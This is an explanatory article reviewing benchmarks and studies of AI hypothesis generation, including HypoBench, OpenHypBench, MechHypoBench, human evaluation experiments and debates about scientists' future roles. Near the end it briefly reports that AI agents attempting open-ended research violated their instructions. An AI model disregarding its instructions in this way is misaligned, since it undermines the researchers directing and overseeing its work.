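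A method with a higher HDR doesn't always predict better. In data about marine ecosystems, the true rule is that places with clearer water and fewer clouds get more sunlight. Every method found both features. HypoGeniC had an HDR of 0.5, below the 0.625 of hypotheses based on general knowledge, but its predictions had a slightly smaller error. Liu and colleagues checked the relationship scores by hand and concluded that the error was the better guide here.

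### What the models already believe

Some of the planted rules are easy to guess. Without seeing any examples, all four models scored above 50% on the simplest admission and shoe-sales rules. A model may correctly propose that good grades help an applicant without learning anything from the data. On the election and personality data, where the weights are random, the models scored below 20% without examples.

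To separate learning from guessing, Liu and colleagues made a second version of each admission dataset with the rule inverted, so that the college admits students with an F in maths. Every model except GPT-4o-mini could still find simple rules, but the average HDR fell below 15% as the rules became more complex. Qwen's score fell to 0% when there were many distractors.

The models can therefore learn a surprising rule when the evidence is clear, but they rely more on general knowledge as the evidence gets harder to read. This is a problem for discovery because scientists often most want to find unexpected patterns in messy data. DeepSeek did best on the complex inverted rules, which may mean reasoning helps when general knowledge doesn't.

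### Results on real data

On the real tasks, Liu and colleagues measured accuracy and had GPT-4o rate the hypotheses for novelty and plausibility from 1 to 5. The table shows the out-of-distribution accuracy and the ratings, averaged over the four models. "Zero-shot" means the model predicted the answer from only a description of the task.

| Method | Accuracy | Novelty | Plausibility |
|---|---|---|---|
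| Zero-shot prediction | 62.9% | – | – |
| Few-shot prompting | 68.5% | – | – |
| Hypotheses from general knowledge | 62.9% | 2.35 | 4.08 |
| Hypotheses from literature only | 61.4% | 2.07 | 4.17 |
| Single-step generation | 67.6% | 2.55 | 3.84 |
| Iterative refinement | 67.5% | 2.80 | 3.75 |
| HypoGeniC | 72.8% | 2.53 | 3.94 |
| Literature + Data | 76.1% | 2.48 | 4.12 |

HypoGeniC beat few-shot prompting by 4.3 points on average. Adding literature raised the average by another 3.3 points, but Qwen improved by only 0.2.

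These averages contradict two statements in *HypoBench*. Liu and colleagues write that hypotheses from the literature alone beat zero-shot prediction, but those hypotheses scored 1.5 points lower. They also write that every data-driven method beat few-shot prompting, but only HypoGeniC and its extension with literature did. Single-step generation and iterative refinement were both about a point worse.

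GPT-4o rated hypotheses from the literature as the most plausible and the least novel, and those from iterative refinement as the reverse. Its instructions partly build in this trade-off, because they define a highly plausible hypothesis as one that fits established knowledge and a highly novel one as one that departs from it. Novelty is also a poor sign of truth here, since iterative refinement had one of the lowest discovery rates on the synthetic data. Liu and colleagues call GPT-4o's ratings preliminary and didn't check them against human ratings.

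### Newer models

In the February 2026 revision of *HypoBench*, Liu and colleagues added o3, a reasoning model that OpenAI released in April 2025. They gave it all the training data at once and asked for exactly 20 hypotheses. They report an average HDR of 0.52 over 11 datasets, although the nine scores they list average 0.55. The model found nearly every feature but still did poorly on complex rules. On the admission data, its HDR fell from 1.00 with two conditions to 0.45 with three and 0.25 with four. On one shoe-sales dataset, o3 scored 0.75, while HypoGeniC with the much weaker GPT-4o-mini scored 0.88.

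In *HypoForge*, Qian, Lei and colleagues (2026) ran *HypoBench* tasks with DeepSeek-V4-Flash, a 2026 model. They measured the share of a task's reference hypotheses that each method covered, rather than HDR. HypoGeniC covered 47%, while few-shot and zero-shot prompting each covered 52%, so HypoGeniC's procedure had no advantage over asking the newer model directly.

HypoForge, their own system, covered 65% of the reference hypotheses. It learns general advice for writing hypotheses by practicing on other tasks, where it can compare its attempts with the reference answers. Its result varied by about 14 points over three runs, more than its lead over few-shot prompting. Nine of the 13 tasks are real ones, where covering a reference hypothesis doesn't prove that a method found the truth.

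### When several explanations fit

Scoring against one list of answers also assumes that only those answers fit the data. Suppose a scientist finds that changing A affects B and C, changing B affects only C, and changing C affects neither A nor B. A may affect C only through B, or it may also affect C directly. Both explanations fit the findings, so a method could lose points for proposing one when the answer list has the other.

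In *HypoSpace*, Chen, Lin and colleagues (2025) avoided this by using small problems for which a program can list every valid explanation. They measured how many of a model's proposals were valid and how much of the full list they covered. As the list grew, the models, including GPT-5, often kept giving valid answers but covered less of it.

Repetition explains how this can happen. If a model gives K explanations a total probability of α, the expected number of different explanations after N attempts is at most K + N(1 − α). Suppose 100 explanations are valid and the model gives five of them a total probability of 95%. After 100 attempts, it finds at most 5 + 100 × 0.05 = 10 of them on average, even if every attempt is valid. Making more attempts is therefore an inefficient way to find the rest.

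### Testing claims by intervention

Two benchmarks from October 2026 test what a hypothesis implies. Researchers at Virginia Tech and Amazon introduced the first, OpenHypBench, in *Searching for What Matters* (2026). They object to scoring hypotheses against a fixed list of answers because the list may omit a valid hypothesis, and because a hypothesis can name the right variables but get the direction, size or conditions of the effect wrong.

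OpenHypBench has 15 artificial tables with 53 to 65 columns and 1 million to 10 million rows. A hidden causal model, a set of equations that calculates each variable from its causes, generates each table. The method receives only the table and the outcome to explain. It might propose that customers who last bought something more than 47 days ago are 6 percentage points more likely to leave. The evaluator then changes the time since purchase in the hidden model, recalculates everything that depends on it, and measures how many more customers leave. This hypothesis counts only if the measured effect is within about 10% of the claimed one.

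Precision is the share of a method's proposals that pass this test, including true ones that the researchers didn't plant. Recall is the share of the 351 planted hypotheses that the method recovers. F1 combines the two into one score from 0 to 1. Every method in the table used Claude Sonnet 4.6, an Anthropic model.

| Method | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| HypAgent | 0.47 | 0.51 | 0.49 |
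| Claude Code | 0.31 | 0.39 | 0.35 |
| Model with sample rows, no code | 0.18 | 0.33 | 0.24 |

Like HypoGeniC, the last method generates hypotheses from examples, but the researchers don't describe an update loop, so it isn't a test of HypoGeniC itself. Claude Code is Anthropic's general coding agent. More than half of the proposals from HypAgent, the researchers' own system, failed.

Like HypoGeniC, HypAgent directs each new search towards what its current hypotheses leave unexplained. It does this by subtracting the variation that its accepted hypotheses explain. Removing this step lowered F1 by 0.13. Removing the step that uses the full data to work out the details of each hypothesis lowered F1 by 0.34.

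HypAgent missed 172 planted hypotheses. In 119 of these cases (69%), it found a relevant variable but got the form or size of the effect wrong. HypoGeniC likewise finds most features on *HypoBench* but describes their effects poorly. Some misses reflect a strict standard, since 32 were wrong only about the size of the effect.

OpenHypBench still relies partly on an answer list, because recall depends on the planted hypotheses. Another Anthropic model, Claude Opus 4.8, suggested the candidates for the planted hypotheses and judges the final matches. Methods that run on a related model may guess its ideas more easily, which could raise their recall.

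The second benchmark, MechHypoBench, tests hypotheses about mechanisms, or how a process produces a result. Xie, Long and colleagues (2026), in *From Scientific Observations to Mechanisms*, argue that judging such hypotheses by matching words is unfair because two people can describe the same mechanism very differently. They took mechanisms from 244 published papers, turned them into equations, and used the equations to generate results for the conditions recorded in unrelated real datasets. They also replaced the specialist terms so that an agent couldn't simply recall the published explanation.

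An agent studies some of the results and writes a hypothesis. A separate model, GPT-5.6 Terra, reads only that hypothesis and predicts whether a result will rise, fall or stay the same when one condition changes, such as the concentration of an ingredient in a chemical reaction. The score is the percentage of these predictions that match the true mechanism. The table shows results on 120 easy and 180 hard tasks.

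| Hypothesis given to the separate model | Easy | Hard |
|---|---|---|
| True mechanism with equations | 96.8% | 97.5% |
| True mechanism in words | 87.6% | 82.9% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's Codex agent | 64.9% | 50.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 in Claude Code | 42.1% | 28.8% |
| Mechanism from a different task | 38.1% | 39.9% |
| None | 16.7% | 16.8% |

GPT-5.6 Sol had the best result of any agent, but on the hard tasks it scored 32 points below a correct description in words. Claude Sonnet 5 scored lower on those tasks than a mechanism taken from a different task. These low scores may be partly due to how Xie and colleagues treat a missing or invalid answer, which they score as if the agent had written nothing. Depending on the setup, 11 to 86 of the 300 tasks had such answers, so the scores reflect both poor hypotheses and failures to give a valid answer.

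Xie and colleagues also tested agents on 40 tasks after giving them summaries of how the results varied with the conditions. The summaries contained no new data, but they raised the scores of GPT-5.6 Sol and DeepSeek-V4-Flash by 10 points each. Both agents had therefore overlooked useful evidence in the data they already had. Their scores were still lower than those of the correct descriptions, so they also had trouble turning the evidence into an explanation.

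## Do the hypotheses help people, and what is left for scientists to do?

People were better at spotting fake reviews and AI-written stories when they were shown three of the lab's hypotheses. However, researchers had chosen those three carefully and did not compare them with advice from a person. Tan expects choosing among hypotheses to become a large part of a scientist's work. Studies from 2026 give that view mixed support.

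### Three hypotheses as a guide

For *Literature Meets Data*, Liu and colleagues recruited 60 people through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies, and randomly split them into two groups. Each person judged 14 texts and earned a 10-cent bonus for every correct answer. The control group worked without help, while the other group read three hypotheses first and marked which ones they used for each text.

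| Task | Without hypotheses | With hypotheses | Gain in points | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI-written stories | 58.86% | 73.05% | 14.19 | 0.01 |
| Fake hotel reviews | 57.14% | 64.58% | 7.44 | 0.04 |

The hypotheses for the stories were that AI writes in a more elaborate and descriptive style, that people make more grammar and punctuation mistakes, and that people sound more conversational. The hypotheses for the reviews were that truthful ones give a balanced account with examples, mention specific dates or circumstances, and include sensory detail about the hotel. Participants used at least one hypothesis for 96% of the stories and 92.5% of the reviews, and every participant called the hypotheses helpful.

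Liu and colleagues give only one set of recruitment figures for the two tasks. Each group had 30 people, and 25 in the control group and 22 in the other finished on time and passed the attention checks. Based on the percentages, these figures are probably for the story task, and the researchers probably didn't split the 60 people between the tasks. On the stories, 73.05% is 225 correct answers out of 308, or 22 people judging 14 texts each. On the reviews, 64.58% is 217 out of 336, which fits 24 people.

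The groups are small, so the size of the gain is uncertain. If the p-values come from ordinary two-sided tests on each person's score, the 95% confidence interval for the gain is about 4 to 25 points for the stories and just above 0 to about 15 points for the reviews.

The attention checks may also have inflated the gain on the stories. They removed five of the 27 people who had hypotheses and finished on time, but only one of the 26 who finished on time without hypotheses. If all six were guessing, and so got half their answers right, including them would cut the gain from 14.2 points to about 10.3.

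A more basic problem is that the control group had no hints. The gain may come from the content of these hypotheses, or from having any sensible checklist that makes people read more carefully. A third group with hints from an experienced hotel manager, or from a published study, would have helped separate the two explanations.

The three hypotheses weren't typical either. Liu and colleagues chose them from a bank that combined literature with HypoRefine, using what they call subjective judgment as well as ablation, which meant removing hypotheses from the bank to see which removals hurt the model's accuracy most. The experiment therefore shows that carefully selected hypotheses can help people, but not that a random one from the bank would.

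Liu and colleagues reply that this kind of selection is "the essence of human-AI collaboration in future scientific processes". They call the experiment a proof of concept and leave the best division of labour to future work. A scientist would pick from the list, but the experiment measures the method and the researchers' judgment together, so nobody can tell how much each contributed.

### Ratings by other readers

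In the second human study, 30 people with graduate degrees in social science read summaries of existing findings, then rated hypotheses about fake reviews from 1 to 5. The study compared the lab's method with two commercial tools: Google's NotebookLM, which answers questions from documents the user uploads, and HyperWrite, which generates hypotheses from a research question.

| Source of hypotheses | Clarity | Novelty | Plausibility |
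|---|---|---|---|
| HypoRefine | 4.22 | 2.85 | 4.21 |
| NotebookLM | 3.71 | 3.01 | 3.65 |
| HyperWrite | 3.08 | 2.15 | 3.32 |

HypoRefine's leads in clarity and plausibility are statistically significant, while NotebookLM's small lead in novelty isn't. Liu and colleagues say that novelty is easier to achieve when a hypothesis doesn't have to be plausible. HypoRefine's novelty score is just below "moderately novel" on the scale. The researchers chose five "representative" hypotheses from each source by hand, so these scores also depend partly on which ones they picked. They didn't include hypotheses written by people, which would have given the scores a more useful reference point.

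The third study tested whether literature and data lead to different ideas. Participants saw one hypothesis from papers and one that HypoGeniC generated from data, and judged whether the second added meaningful information to the first. Three people judged each of 50 pairs per task. A majority found new information in 84% of the pairs about reviews and 80% of those about AI-written stories.

Liu and colleagues conclude that the two sources complement each other, but high percentages of differing pairs are likely even if they don't. If both banks contained the same 20 distinct ideas, 95% of randomly drawn pairs would still differ. A better test would compare each data-driven hypothesis with the whole list from the literature.

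### Why the lab wants people involved

Zhou and colleagues recommended human oversight in their first paper because HypoGeniC has little protection against stereotypes. The algorithm rewards any hypothesis that predicts the labels. If a company's managers have favoured men, its hiring records will support a hypothesis that applicants who mention women's sports teams are less likely to get the job. This hypothesis would accurately describe past decisions and could help expose the bias, but someone might read it as a fact about the applicants. Oversight only partly guards against stereotypes, since many people already find them plausible. Zhou and colleagues also warned that hypotheses may reveal personal information in the data.

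In *Literature Meets Data*, Liu and colleagues contrast their work with systems that write entire research papers. They say they focus on hypothesis generation because it is "crucial to preserve human agency and oversight" in research.

Tan gave a fuller argument in the October 2025 essay *The Mirage of Autonomous AI Scientists*. Tan argues that science is limited mainly by money, time and attention, whereas many AI leaders assume that smarter systems will bring more breakthroughs. If AI produced millions of papers, scientists might never notice the few that mattered, and every new hypothesis would add to the queue for laboratories and fieldwork. As AI makes ideas and papers easier to produce, Tan expects scientists to spend more of their effort as selectors, who decide what to pursue, and evaluators, who gather the information for those decisions and check the results. Tan repeated this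 prediction in a January 2026 talk, *Science in the Age of AI*.

The essay gives two reasons for keeping these roles human. What counts as an important problem depends on people's values and priorities. And even an AI that chose well couldn't be accountable for its choices, whereas a scientist who publishes a result has to take responsibility for it.

Neither reason depends on how capable AI is, so better AI wouldn't refute either one. But they justify a smaller human role than Tan describes. A lab head is accountable for the lab's work even when junior colleagues chose most of the experiments, and could be accountable for an AI's choices in the same way. So how much of the selecting and evaluating scientists should do themselves still depends on how well AI does it.

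If AI does most research, people will also need a way to learn how to judge it. Tan accepts that students still need to practise designing experiments, writing code and replicating results, and proposes separate tools for training.

### Steering invention

In the January talk, Tan also proposed a use for hallucination, the tendency of language models to state things that have no basis in fact. The lab uses data and literature to steer the models' inventions towards good hypotheses instead of trying to eliminate hallucination. Zhou and colleagues had already suggested that HypoGeniC works because models "hallucinate" combinations of relevant ideas and the algorithm picks the valuable ones. They compare this to the daydream in which the chemist August Kekulé reportedly discovered the structure of benzene.

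The comparison to daydreaming makes the process sound freer than it was in *Literature Meets Data*. Liu and colleagues set the models' temperature, which controls how random their output is, almost to zero, so the models nearly always chose the most likely next word. The researchers didn't test whether more randomness would produce better hypotheses.

The lab has since built tools for the wider process. On IdeaHub, part of its website hypogenic.ai, scientists rate and discuss research ideas from people and AI, and can say which ones interest them. They can also look for ideas that others have ignored.

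Agent4Science, launched in 2026, gives AI a larger role. The UChicago Data Science Institute describes it as a social network for science whose participants are AI agents. People give each agent a personality and a field of expertise, then observe and direct it. The agents share papers, write peer reviews and debate one another. Reviewing is a form of evaluation, which Tan's essay assigns to scientists, so the lab is letting AI attempt some of their work. The institute presents human oversight as central to the design, but doesn't report how good the agents' reviews are.

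### Who judges ideas well?

Current models are poor substitutes for expert reviewers, according to the largest study of the question. In *Contemporary AI lacks the imagination to diverge or negate in science*, Bao, Wu and colleagues (2026) gave 26 AI systems the research question and background from recent preprints (papers shared before peer review), withheld the original hypotheses, and asked for new ones. The preprints' authors then rated the new hypotheses on novelty, feasibility and probability of being true, and said whether they would adopt them. The study involved 6,749 scientists in biology, medicine, chemistry and social science.

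Bao and colleagues also asked three models to rate the hypotheses on the same scales. No model's ratings correlated above 0.35 with the scientists' on any measure, where 1 would be perfect agreement. This supports Tan's case for human evaluators and gives more reason to distrust the novelty and plausibility scores in *HypoBench*, which came from GPT-4o.

But the scientists were more willing to adopt ideas that resembled their own work, and they gave the chance that an idea was true about two and a half times as much weight as its novelty. If choosing among ideas becomes scientists' main task, these preferences could filter out the unexpected ideas that AI is supposed to supply.

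A model can also learn some of this judgment. Bao and colleagues trained Qwen3-14B, a small open model, on the scientists' ratings. In 69% of pairs of biology hypotheses, it identified the one that a scientist had rated as more novel. For comparison, peer reviewers at academic conferences agreed about which of two papers was better 61% of the time. The figures come from different materials, so they don't prove that the model is better than a reviewer, but the model's result suggests that training can improve on the weak results from untrained models. All these ratings are opinions, and the study didn't test which hypotheses were true.

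Scientists also gave AI ideas their lowest ratings in social science, the source of most of the Chicago lab's real tasks. The models proposed fewer null hypotheses (claims that there is no effect or relationship) than scientists did. Testing such hypotheses can save other researchers from a dead end. HypoGeniC is badly suited to finding them because a claim that a feature doesn't matter gives the model no way to predict a label. Such a claim would tend to score near chance and drop out of the bank.

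### Does AI widen the choice?

Tan's division of labour assumes that AI gives scientists a wider range of ideas to select from. Tang and Yang (2026), in *AI Research Agents Narrow Scientific Exploration*, found the opposite. They gave AI agents sets of five related papers, let most of the agents search for more, and asked for new research ideas. They collected 219,655 ideas in 155 research areas, using five agent designs and five language models.

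Tang and Yang turned each idea and each human paper into an embedding to measure how far apart they were in meaning. Although the instructions had explicitly asked for novelty, the average distance between AI ideas in the same area was 0.554, compared with 0.599 between human papers, a difference of 7.5%. The AI ideas also stayed closer to the papers they started from, at an average distance of 0.322, compared with 0.410 for later human papers that cited the same work.

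Part of this gap may come from the design. An idea that blends five related papers will be near the middle of them, while researchers writing a later paper also draw on their own data, their other projects and everything else they have read. Four of the five models were also fairly small, but size can't explain the whole result, because GPT-5.4, the strongest of the five, had the largest gap on both measures. More encouragingly, Bao and colleagues found that models that reason before answering produced more varied hypotheses than those that don't.

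Tang and Yang studied research ideation from papers alone. HypoGeniC also uses labelled examples, which can reveal patterns that no paper mentions. Their result therefore casts more doubt on literature-based methods than on data-driven ones.

### Choosing experiments and finishing research

One of the choices Tan assigns to selectors is which experiments to run, and in AI research a model can now make that choice more efficiently than specialists. Jaffe and Sherburn tested this in *TasteVal* (2026) with eight open-ended research tasks. They recruited 24 experts who had direct experience of the topics and had recently worked at organisations such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford. Each expert first spent 4 to 16 paid hours reviewing the literature. At least two experts attempted each task, and the best attempt became the baseline.

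The experts and the models chose experiments and interpreted the results, while the same coding agent did the programming for everyone so that differences in coding skill wouldn't affect the comparison. Claude Opus 5.5, an Anthropic model, used computing power 2.3 times as efficiently as the best expert attempts. The models' efficiency on this measure has doubled about every three months since December 2025.

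This is strong evidence that skill is not a reason to reserve the choice of experiments for people. It doesn't test the partnership that Tan recommends, because the experts weren't allowed to use AI to design experiments or interpret results. The researchers also chose the problems, so the models didn't have to decide which questions were worth asking.

Agents did much worse when they had to turn a question into a finished paper. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), Kirgis and colleagues took two research questions from unpublished submissions to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, so that the agents couldn't find or remember the answers. The agents did all the engineering, but the original authors reviewed the resulting papers and rejected both. Among other problems, agents violated their instructions.

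Two papers are a small sample, and stronger models have appeared since the study came out in July. The reviewers had also written their own papers on the same questions, which may have made them harder to please, given the preference for familiar ideas that Bao and colleagues found. Even so, the contrast with *TasteVal* is plausible. Choosing the next experiment is easier when someone has already defined the problem and how to score progress, while someone writing a paper also has to decide what would count as a convincing answer.
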